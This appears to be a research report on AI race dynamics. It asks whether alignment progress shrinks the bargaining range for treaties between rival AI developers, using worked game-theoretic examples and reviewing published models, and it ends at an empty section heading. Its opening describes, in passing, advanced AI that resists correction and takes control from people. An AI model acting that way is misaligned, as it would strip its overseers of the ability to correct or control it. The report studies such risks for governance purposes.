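# Does Progress on AI Alignment Weaken the Incentive for a Cooperative Settlement?

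## The argument and a worked bargaining example

AI alignment is the field of research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its researchers worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly every mental task, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. Such a system with the wrong goals might resist correction and take control away from people, perhaps permanently. Misalignment risk is the chance that a powerful AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and causes a catastrophe.

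A handful of companies want to build AGI first, and many executives and politicians describe the United States and China as competitors in the same race. Part of the attraction is power, since advocates of racing expect AGI to give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate every rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains this argument but rejects its conclusion. A close race also tempts everyone to take risks with safety, because while one team tests its system, another can pull ahead.

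That gives the racers a reason to stop racing. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) called this a collective action problem because an accident with advanced AI would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of developing it first would go to one party. They thought developers could very probably avoid the danger with abundant time and careful central effort, but that an arms race might not allow such caution. Rivals who believe this have reason to bargain even if they detest each other.

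Suppose alignment research makes a hurried project less likely to end in disaster. Racing then becomes more attractive, especially to whoever expects to win. The research may therefore reduce the pressure to reach an agreement, most of all on the party in the strongest position. That doesn't make alignment research a mistake, since a lower chance of catastrophe is worth having with or without a treaty.

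### Restraint, division and the no-agreement outcome

A cooperative settlement is an agreement among rivals about the race, and it can contain two kinds of promise, restraint and division. Under restraint, the rivals limit the race itself, for example by pausing, capping the size of their systems, or holding development to the speed of safety work. Under division, they agree on what the winner will share with the others, such as money, technology or a say in decisions. Restraint makes it more likely that there will be a prize at all, while division changes who gets it. A treaty can do both, and Shulman and Armstrong wrote that agreements might allow both more controlled development and a sharing of the benefits among all powers.

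Whether a party signs depends on what it expects if the talks fail. Bargaining theorists call this the disagreement point, but this report calls it the no-agreement outcome. In this case, that outcome is a race. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to the no-agreement outcome. A good negotiator can help the parties find a deal inside the range but cannot help them if the range is empty. Inspectors cannot help then either, because "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," according to an analysis of AI arms control in War on the Rocks, a security-policy publication.

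### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Two parties, a leader and a laggard, are in a race to build AI. The future that a successful, controlled AI would bring is worth 1. The leader has a 0.8 chance of winning the race, and the winner takes everything. The race ends in a catastrophe, worth 0 to both parties, with probability *m*. If the parties strike a deal instead, they proceed more carefully, the risk of catastrophe falls to 0.1, and the leader receives an agreed share *s* of the future. Payoffs are linear, so half the future is worth half as much as the whole.

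The leader expects 0.8 × (1 − *m*) from a race, and the laggard expects 0.2 × (1 − *m*). The leader expects 0.9 × *s* from a deal, and the laggard expects 0.9 × (1 − *s*). Each side signs if the deal gives it at least as much as the race. The table compares a dangerous race with a safer one.

| | Race risk *m* = 0.5 | Race risk *m* = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's payoff from racing | 0.40 | 0.68 |
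| Laggard's payoff from racing | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Smallest share the leader accepts | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Largest leader's share the laggard concedes | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Joint gain from a deal | 0.40 | 0.05 |

When the race carries a 0.5 risk of killing everyone, the leader would accept less than half of the future and the laggard would concede almost nine tenths of it, so nearly any reasonable treaty falls within that range. At a risk of 0.15, the range is much narrower, and the leader's share must fall between 0.76 and 0.81. Real deals also lose some value, because inspections expose secrets and delay postpones benefits. If these losses come to 0.1, the deal yields 0.8 in total, less than the 0.85 the parties jointly expect from the safer race, so no division can satisfy both. At a risk of 0.5, the same loss would hardly matter.

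Theorists still predict where in the range the parties will end up by defaulting to a solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, in which the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the no-agreement outcome. With linear payoffs, each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus. At *m* = 0.5 the surplus is 0.4, so the leader gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is a share of 0.67, and the laggard gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30. At *m* = 0.15 the surplus is 0.05, so the leader's share rises to 0.78 and the laggard's expected payoff falls to 0.195.

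The deal is worth 0.9 in total in both cases, so if the parties agree, making the race safer only moves some of that value from the laggard to the leader. A laggard that expects a deal therefore loses from this kind of progress, even though the same progress would help it if the talks broke down (0.17 instead of 0.10). The split shifts because a party benefits from a safer race only if it wins, so each percentage point off the risk adds 0.8 of a point to the leader's fallback and 0.2 of a point to the laggard's. In an even race, the Nash split would stay at half each whatever the risk, but the bargaining range would still shrink.

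So far only the race has become safer, but alignment research could also make the careful path safer. The bargaining range depends on the joint gain from a deal, which is the risk of the race minus the risk under the deal. If researchers find methods that work only when developers have time to apply them, the risk under a deal might drop to 0.02 while the race stays at 0.5, and the gain grows to 0.48. Now suppose nobody knows how to align a powerful system even with plenty of time, so that the race carries a risk of 0.5 and a careful joint project 0.45. The gain is then 0.05, the same as in the safer race above. Except in the case of an agreement not to build at all, the parties have room to bargain only if they believe that the agreement would reduce the danger, however much they fear the race.

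People disagree sharply about how much safety extra time would add. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument for racing that says slowing AI development would slow alignment too, because alignment researchers need advanced systems to study and may soon use them as research assistants. If that is right, the gap in safety between racing and going slower was never large. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote in Time in 2023 that whether rushing makes sense at all depends partly on how much safety is gained by going slower.

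A pause can also change who wins, because it gives the laggard time to catch up. Suppose it brings the odds to fifty-fifty and the parties promise nothing about sharing. The leader then expects 0.45 from the pause, and prefers it to racing only if the race carries a risk of about 0.44 or more. If the risk is only 0.15, the leader expects 0.68 from racing. It might still accept a pause in that case, but the laggard would have to offer a credible promise about how the gains would be divided.

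A dangerous race also leaves room for error. Suppose the leader thinks it has a 0.9 chance of winning while the laggard puts its own chance at 0.4. These beliefs can't both be right, and they add up to 1.3. At *m* = 0.5 a deal is still possible, because the shared loss from racing is bigger than the disagreement. Below a risk of about 0.31 it is not, and two parties who would both gain from an agreement talk themselves out of it. (The example also leaves out risk compensation, the tendency to spend part of a safety gain on faster or more careless development.)

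### What remains when the risk is zero

If the misalignment risk is zero with or without a deal and payoffs are linear, the bargaining range shrinks to a single point. The leader wants at least 0.8 and the laggard will concede at most 0.8, so neither gains anything by signing.

Linear payoffs are a strong assumption, though. Most people would not swap a guaranteed comfortable life for a coin flip between destitution and twice the wealth. A common way to represent this is to let satisfaction rise with the square root of the share, so that a quarter of the future is half as good as all of it. The leader's race is then worth 0.8 × √1 = 0.8, and a guaranteed share of 0.64 is just as good, because √0.64 = 0.8. The laggard's race is worth 0.2, which a guaranteed share of 0.04 matches. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to racing if the leader's share is between 0.64 and 0.96, even with no risk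 of catastrophe. The deal insures each side against losing and stays valuable as long as neither knows who will win, which is why the timing of a promise to share matters.

Some of the relevant parties may not have preferences of that shape, as Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on how groups with different moral views might divide the long-run future. Someone who wants as much as possible of one particular thing, on a cosmic scale, values the last galaxy as highly as the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such preferences may become more common as people grow enormously rich and have all they want of the goods that satisfy them quickly.

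Trade is another motive in their essay that survives perfect alignment. Parties who want different things can each get close to everything they hoped for from the same future. One group may want a pleasant, familiar utopia, for which the Milky Way is ample, while another may want to create as much wellbeing as possible and will take the remaining galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful where both sides have linear preferences over the same resources. In their example, two worshippers who agree that devotion is important but disagree about which god to worship have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. They also warn that threats can cancel out the gains from trade, because a party can extort concessions by committing to make things worse by the other's standards.

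A conflict would also do damage of its own. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to attack the project before it finishes, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. In the worked example, a fight that destroyed a tenth of the future's value would open a bargaining range from 0.72 to 0.82 even at zero misalignment risk. Better alignment does not obviously reduce the rival's motive to attack. A rival may well fear a project that its owner is sure to control more than one that will probably fail, since only the controlled project delivers the military advantage.

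Katzke and Futerman describe another danger that alignment would not remove: whoever controls an ASI would hold extreme power at home as well as abroad, and could escape democratic checks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a longer list, including deliberate misuse, a gradual handover of power to obedient machines, and a chain of social disruptions that ends in collapse. These dangers give a society good reasons to want restraint, but it is less clear whether they would influence the negotiators, because a government or company that expects to hold the concentrated power may not count it as a loss.

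### Prisoner's dilemma or something else

The bargaining example assumes that the parties keep any deal they make. Whether they would want to also depends on the risk. Many advocates of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with payoffs of 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a party that races alone and 0 for its rival. Racing is the better choice against a rival who races (2 instead of 0) and against one who doesn't (4 instead of 3), so a bare promise of restraint is worthless.

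Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, pointed out that adding a chance of ruin changes the game. She started from an ordinary arms race, in which building costs 1 unit and a party that builds alone takes 10 from the other. In her "suicide race", any building at all destroys everything, so that everyone loses 10. In between lies the "safety-or-suicide race", where building brings ruin with some probability and the arms race resumes if everyone survives. One player's payoffs look like this:

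| Chance of ruin if anyone builds | Neither builds | Builds alone | Only the rival builds | Both build | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 | Always build |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 | Copy the rival |
| 1 | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 | Never build |

With Grace's payoffs, the game changes at 0.45 and 0.9. Below 0.45 it is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.45 and 0.9 it is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. Above 0.9 no rational player builds. Grace stressed that she made up the parameters, so the exact thresholds mean nothing. The order of the games matters, because alignment research moves the players from the stag hunt, where restraint sustains itself once both sides trust each other, toward the prisoner's dilemma, where each side is better off cheating.

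*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives a formula for how low the risk must fall before cheating becomes tempting. Let winning be worth *W*, losing −*W*, and doom −*D*. Building while the rival abstains is worth *W* if the builder keeps control and −*D* if it doesn't, so with a chance of doom *q* its expected value is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This beats abstaining only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, which is roughly the figure that Hunter Ash, whom the post sets out to rebut, had used to dismiss any AI treaty. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1 per cent. So a good deal of alignment progress could happen before cheating became tempting, provided that the people in charge see human extinction as vastly worse than victory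 is good. Some of the post's readers doubted that they do. One noted that a leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may fear dying before a slow, safe path produces the cure.

The post assumes an even race, and its author notes in a footnote that a favourite can reach a further stage, "deadlock", in which it prefers a race to mutual restraint. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the leader in the worked example, with its 0.8 chance of winning, reaches deadlock when the risk falls below about 6 per cent. Between 6 and 10 per cent, it wants a mutual pause but also wants to cheat on it. Below 6 per cent, it no longer wants the pause, even with perfect inspection, and only some payment could persuade it to join. The laggard prefers a mutual pause at every level of risk.

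A safer race can also raise the level of trust that cooperation requires, even while the game remains a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, with 2 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. On those numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is above one in nine. They infer that verification of an ASI treaty could be "far from perfect" and still suffice, because mutual cooperation is so much better than mutual defection. By the same reasoning, if a safer race narrowed that gap so that mutual cooperation was worth 3 instead of 10, the required confidence would rise to one half, and inspectors would have a much harder job.

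Low risk does not always make racing wise, partly because safety work can also benefit a rival. In one of Grace's spreadsheet models, unaligned AGI carries only a 7 per cent chance of doom and the opponent is racing flat out, yet the best move is to put everything into safety, because half of the benefit reaches the opponent, who will probably win. She does not consider the models very accurate and uses them to show how poorly intuition predicts the best move. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she adds that people may be racing without being in a game that rewards it, much as rival cities might compete to drag in wooden horses without knowing what is inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that racing is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's. They concede that it may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but reply that an actor's own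 conduct affects whether the opponent races.

### Where the parts of the argument come from

The comparison with arms control is older than the current AI industry. The abstract of *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) describes a dispute between writers who wanted regulation to slow the approach to human-level AI and others who expected competition between jurisdictions to defeat such regulation. Carl Shulman set out to discuss how AI differs from nuclear weapons in this respect. His later paper with Stuart Armstrong argues that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from nuclear treaties, because merely developing the technology endangers everyone. But coordination would be harder, because computers and skilled researchers are easier to hide than uranium and a state that cheated successfully might be too powerful to punish.

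According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, chapter 14 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a race dynamic in which all sides sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would improve safety, slow progress, reduce the damage from conflict, and make the outcome more equal. Equal outcomes may also be easier to compromise over than one would expect. Some of these benefits would remain even if the technical danger vanished.

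Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which shared danger fails to prevent a race. The United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds back, and it regards a Chinese ASI as just as bad as an uncontrolled one. It builds, because holding back seems riskier. They use this example to show why a state might knowingly endanger humanity, and they argue that agreement and verification can lower the risk that China builds. Alignment research instead lowers the risk of losing control. If the United States had cut that risk to 2 per cent in their example, it would hold back only if it put the chance of China building ASI below 2 per cent.

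Grace came closest to making the whole argument about restraint when she remarked that very low odds of destroying the world would turn the game back into an ordinary arms race. She said this in passing, to support the view that nobody should take an arms race for granted. On division, Moorhouse and MacAskill come closest when they say that the outcome of any bargaining process depends sensitively on the balance of power and on what would happen without an agreement, and that this can change over time. They add that people who bargain now might get most of what they want from goods that soon satisfy them. Once very rich, the same people would want ever more of whatever they still lacked, so a bargain made then could not satisfy them as easily.

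## The "Racing to the Precipice" model and what rivals know

The worked example treated the danger of a race as a fixed number, but the danger depends on how much care the racers take. That depends in turn on how close their rivals are and what the racers know about them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) studies this with a small model, which is the starting point for much of the later work on AI races.

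### How the model works

Each of *n* teams starts with a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

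Enmity, *e*, measures how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The importance of capability is µ. A team can add at most 1 point to its score by dropping all precautions, so skill usually decides the race when µ is large, and recklessness usually decides it when µ is small.

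Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium under three states of knowledge. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own.

If the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level *s*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would already have won 1/*n* of the time, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

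If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams take more precautions because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risks. The most capable team still always wins, so a disaster can happen only if that team is fairly weak.

If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team must set its own slightly below *s* − Δ to overtake. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It holds back only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, which is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing its place.

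The formulas give these disaster risks:

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| The same with *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| The same with five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

In the first row, two bitter rivals who know nothing take every precaution because neither can tell whether cutting corners would change the result. With full knowledge of each other, the same rivals run a 42 per cent risk, because a team that finds a rival close behind has to cut corners. When enmity is high, private knowledge is less dangerous than public knowledge because the winner takes risks only if every team is weak, which is much rarer than two teams being close. With two teams, the private risk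 falls with the square of µ and the public risk only in proportion to µ, which explains the roughly tenfold gap in the fourth row. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, public information can be safer than private when recklessness matters more than skill and enmity is low, as in the last row.

Enmity also determines what kind of deal the laggard would sign. Suppose both teams promise complete safety. The leader still wins, and the laggard gets 1 − *e* for certain. At *e* = 1 that is zero, the same as it gets from a disaster, so a deal that only promises safety offers it nothing. It would sign only if the deal also shared the gains. Sharing them would in effect lower *e*, which is why *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) takes this model as its starting point.

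### Adding alignment progress

The model has no term for alignment research. A simple way to add one is to multiply every chance of disaster by a danger factor *d*, so that a project with safety *s* ends in disaster with probability *d*(1 − *s*). At *d* = 1 the model is unchanged, and at *d* = 0.5 alignment research has halved the chance of disaster at any given level of safety. The results below are calculated from the model's assumptions with this factor added, and are not findings of the original paper.

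Suppose capabilities are public and both teams have the new methods. Let *P* be the chance that the leader's AI works. If the laggard overtakes by running Δ less safety, its own AI works with probability *P* − *d*Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*P*. It therefore overtakes whenever *eP* is greater than *d*Δ. To prevent this, the leader must cut its own precautions until *P* falls to *d*Δ/*e*, which happens at a safety level of 1 − 1/*d* + Δ/*e*. But the laggard cannot go below zero precautions, so the leader can always keep a safety level of Δ without being overtaken. The leader's safety level is therefore the larger of Δ and 1 − 1/*d* + Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

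Better alignment tempts the laggard in two ways. The prize is more likely to survive, and the corners it has to cut in order to win it are less dangerous. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the race goes like this:

| Danger factor *d* | Leader's safety | Disaster risk | Joint gain from a deal | Laggard's gain from cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
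| 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

In the table's deal, both teams promise to take complete precautions. The leader gets a payoff of 1 and the laggard gets 0.5. They lose both payoffs if the race ends in disaster, so their joint gain from the deal is 1.5 times the disaster risk.

Partial progress on alignment makes this race riskier at first. Cutting the danger by 23 per cent raises the risk from 0.40 to 0.54, and researchers have to cut the danger by about 43 per cent before the race is as safe as it was at the start. Over the first 23 per cent, alignment research therefore increases the joint gain from a deal. After that, the laggard has no precautions left to drop, so each further advance lowers the risk and the joint gain shrinks. By *d* = 0.2, it is about a third of its initial value.

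The last column differs from the others because the reward for cheating grows with every advance, including the early ones that make the deal more valuable. A laggard that secretly breaks the deal by dropping just over 0.3 of its safety wins the race and gets 1 − 0.3*d* instead of 0.5. If the model is even roughly right, a treaty on precautions would need better inspection after each alignment breakthrough, even if the breakthrough had made the race safer.

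The result depends on enmity. At *e* = 1, the laggard already takes no precautions when *d* = 1, so the risk starts at 0.70 and falls steadily as alignment progress lowers *d*, reaching 0.35 at *d* = 0.5. At *e* = 0.25, a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety when *d* = 1, but the risk then rises from zero to a peak of 0.37 at about *d* = 0.53. Rivals on fairly good terms can lose the most from partial progress because they were being careful beforehand.

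The risk also depends on who has the new methods. If only the leader can halve its danger, the laggard would face the old danger if it overtook but could expect a safer result if it stayed behind. At enmity 0.5, the leader can then raise its safety to 0.73, and the risk falls to 0.13, compared with 0.35 if both teams have the methods. This result counts against the view that safety research should always go to everyone, although a laggard with worse methods is harmless only while it stays behind.

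### Published results on risk compensation

Robert Trager and four colleagues studied how competition offsets safety gains in their safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model, which the research group Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which a breakthrough makes many AI systems easy to align at little cost. Every company and government learns of it, yet some years later the systems in use are as risky as ever, because companies have used the whole safety gain to increase performance. In the SPT model, safety improvements are guaranteed to help only when companies are already at a "performance boundary", where increasing performance further is too expensive. The laggard that takes no precautions in the calculation above is in much the same position.

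Modeling Cooperation considers a complete offset possible but calls a net rise in risk highly unlikely in practice. A net rise requires an improvement that scales to every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The danger factor *d* scales that way, and *Racing to the Precipice* uses an extreme rule, under which the higher score always wins. So the rise from 0.40 to 0.54 can happen under those assumptions, but it would be a mistake to expect it in general. The more robust finding is that competition offsets some of the gain.

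*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), does find a net rise, using a multi-period model. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, moving at random through three levels of knowledge. At the third level, the technology is safe. In each period, a state may wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*.

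In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait, and use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but both states use the most powerful version if they draw level. Below 17 per cent, they use it at every stage. An advance that lowered the risk of that version from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Stafford and colleagues chose the least dangerous equilibrium whenever there were several, so these are the best cases. At higher enmity, states are reckless sooner, and safety research is more likely to reduce the overall risk, as intended.

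Safety work can backfire even without competition. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single lab that chooses how far to push capabilities, given the safety work others have done. If the people at the lab prefer life without AI to an AI catastrophe, they won't use a very dangerous technology, and safety work can raise the chance of catastrophe by making the technology worth using. The post compares this with aviation. If aircraft had remained as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would have flown and fewer would have crashed. Later safety work did make each flight much safer, partly because reckless flying has limited benefits. The post's more extreme results, in which safety work keeps backfiring, depend on the lab's potential gains from greater capability being unlimited.

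Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, vary firms' resources instead of the quality of safety methods. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can go to safety as well as speed. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, and the firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda says in an explanation published by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

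Those firms have a strong motive for a common rule. According to the Chicago account, this motive may explain why AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race. The motive would presumably weaken if alignment research made AGI worth having again. In the model, individual firms also have a reason for restraint, because a firm that can credibly commit to going slower causes its rivals to slow down too.

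These models imply that a negotiator should care about the level of danger after the racers have responded to an advance in alignment. A laboratory result that halves the failure rate of a given system may reduce the danger of the race by much less, or even increase it, so the motive for a deal may remain.

### When the laggard cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that risk is highest when the teams are equally capable, because a leader with no lead would fall behind if it took any precautions. Stafford and colleagues find that this is only sometimes true. A laggard that is far behind, or that would not mind losing much, waits to catch up before deploying anything. But if enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology gives it a real chance of winning, it deploys early and unsafely. In that case, catching up would make it more careful, because it could get the same performance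 with less risk.

Their condition can be simplified. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, and that this means a loss of *e*. Let δ be the chance that deploying now causes a disaster, and let *f* be the chance that it ends the race, by victory or disaster. Deploying spares the laggard the loss of *e* if the race ends, but a disaster means a loss of 1. So it deploys if *e* × *f* is greater than δ. With enmity of 0.6 and *f* of 0.25, it accepts any risk below 15 per cent. Alignment progress that cut the risk from 20 to 11 per cent would therefore lead the laggard to deploy instead of waiting. The leader might then deploy early as well, to finish the race before the laggard caused a disaster.

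In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players could choose unsafe development to move faster and earn more immediately, and being behind made them more likely to do so. This supports the idea that laggards take risks out of desperation, but it doesn't show how people treat a danger to everyone, because the danger in the game was a private setback for a player who won or tied.

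*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives two states a simpler choice, to pause or to race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the 2013 model, a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the 2026 model, even bitter enemies can see a catastrophe as far worse than defeat. If they see it as bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the gap between them. Near parity, they tend to race. When the gap is wider, one possible outcome is what the paper calls "Subversion", in which the leader is frightened enough to pause but the laggard races to overtake it. A leader's fear is therefore not enough for a settlement. If the risk were lower than 15 per cent, states would presumably have to see a catastrophe as even worse before they would pause.

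*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes a more radical view, that fear of catastrophe hardly affects the decision to race. It argues that every player suffers the harm from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares moving now with waiting, and the choice depends on the fear of coming second. This holds if a player's own choice makes little difference to the total danger, but it fails in the models above, where a team that cuts corners makes its own victory more dangerous. Even where the argument holds, the shared harm still matters in a negotiation, because two states may each be right to race while the other is racing and still both gain a great deal from a deal that stops them together.

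### Whether disclosure makes the race safer

Any agreement with inspectors reveals something about capabilities, so the claim that such knowledge is dangerous would, if true, weaken the case for arms control. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revised the claim by relaxing the 2013 model's assumption that the higher score always wins. In the newer model, two states still have random capabilities and trade safety for performance, but a higher score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 95 per cent at 10. The 2013 model is the limiting case in which decisiveness is infinite.

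Disclosure has two opposing effects. If it shows that the states are far apart, the laggard stops taking risks to win a race it will probably lose. But states that learn they are close both cut their precautions to get ahead. The first effect is stronger at low and moderate decisiveness, so public information is safer than private. The second is stronger in very decisive races, which makes private information safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with enmity of 0.9, in which the switch happens at a decisiveness of 6. They agree with the older model that it is safest if nobody knows even their own capability, but few governments or companies are in that position.

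When decisiveness is high, a small cut in precautions can win the race. As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, the same cut mostly adds danger, so close rivals become much more careful. States that can't see each other become careful more gradually, because each is reacting to its own place in the field rather than to a particular rival.

The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check this, its air force believed the country was far behind, and it built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. On the paper's reading, private information about a large gap caused a buildup that the truth might have prevented. But the Americans learned in 1961 that they were ahead, and by 1965 they had more than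 a thousand missiles, so ignorance can't explain most of the buildup. The paper also uses South Africa's secret nuclear programme to show how secrecy avoids a race between close competitors. That case fits the model even less well, because the superpowers were far ahead of South Africa. Both cases were chosen as illustrations and don't test the model.

The atomic bomb is a better example for judging when to disclose. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans and British were much surer that a bomb would work, and secrecy and spending had increased. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that decisiveness rises as a technology nears completion. If AI follows the same pattern, inspections that reduce racing in the early years could increase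 it near the end, which is a reason to begin them early. Another reason not to wait is that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, according to the summary of Fudenberg and Koh's findings in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

A public warning about danger can also reveal how advanced a laboratory's project is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof that its system is dangerous and decides whether to publish it. Publishing lets others build defences, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if rivals speed up, and they keep quiet more often.

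Rewarding laboratories for reporting does not remove the problem. Up to a point, doubling the total reward for a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one sets off a sprint, so sprints become four times as common. Ding finds, however, that laboratories whose only reward is a lower risk of a shared accident publish only when the defences are worth more than the extra racing, so their warnings reduce the danger on balance. Warnings have a mixed effect on the prospects for a settlement, because evidence that ought to frighten rivals into talks can also convince them that they have no time to talk.

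### Optimism hidden by fear

Knowledge of rivals also matters in a negotiation, because the parties need roughly compatible ideas of who would win without a deal. In their review of earlier work, Emery-Xu and colleagues trace this idea to research on war, where two states that are both too confident of victory may fight even though each would have done better to settle. They cite a result that peace is certain only if the combined losses from war would be large enough. A dangerous AI race can produce combined losses that large.

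That is why the over-confident pair in the worked example could still agree while the race was dangerous. In a milder case, two parties put their own chances of winning at 0.7 and 0.5, and a deal would leave a risk of 0.1. If the race risk is 0.5, they expect 0.35 and 0.25 from racing. That totals 0.6, well short of the 0.9 that the deal is worth, so they can sign without finding out that their beliefs conflict. If the race risk is below 0.25, no division can satisfy both. At 0.25, the sum of their estimates, 1.2, multiplied by 0.75 equals the deal's value of 0.9, and at any lower risk they expect more from racing than the deal can provide.

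Accurate information would lower that threshold. If the parties learned that their true chances were 0.6 and 0.4, they would have room for a deal at any race risk above 0.1. So disclosure becomes more important to the talks as the race becomes safer. Disclosure can also make the race more dangerous if it shows that the parties are close. The added danger gives both sides more reason to settle, but it leaves everyone worse off if the talks fail. Each party may also prefer to hide its strength. In work on arms races that Emery-Xu and colleagues review, states conceal their capabilities to get better terms, even when doing so makes war more likely.

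If two parties sign a deal because they fear the race, the deal does not correct their optimism about winning it. If they sign at a race risk of 0.5 and split the gains evenly, the first expects 0.50 from the deal and the second 0.40. If alignment research then makes the race safer while the risk under the deal stays at 0.1, the first party would rather race once the race risk falls below about 0.29. At that point the second could still keep it in the deal by offering better terms, but below 0.25 no terms would satisfy both. Below 0.20 the second party also wants to leave the original deal, and each expects to do better by racing, at the other's expense.

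## Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing and pacing

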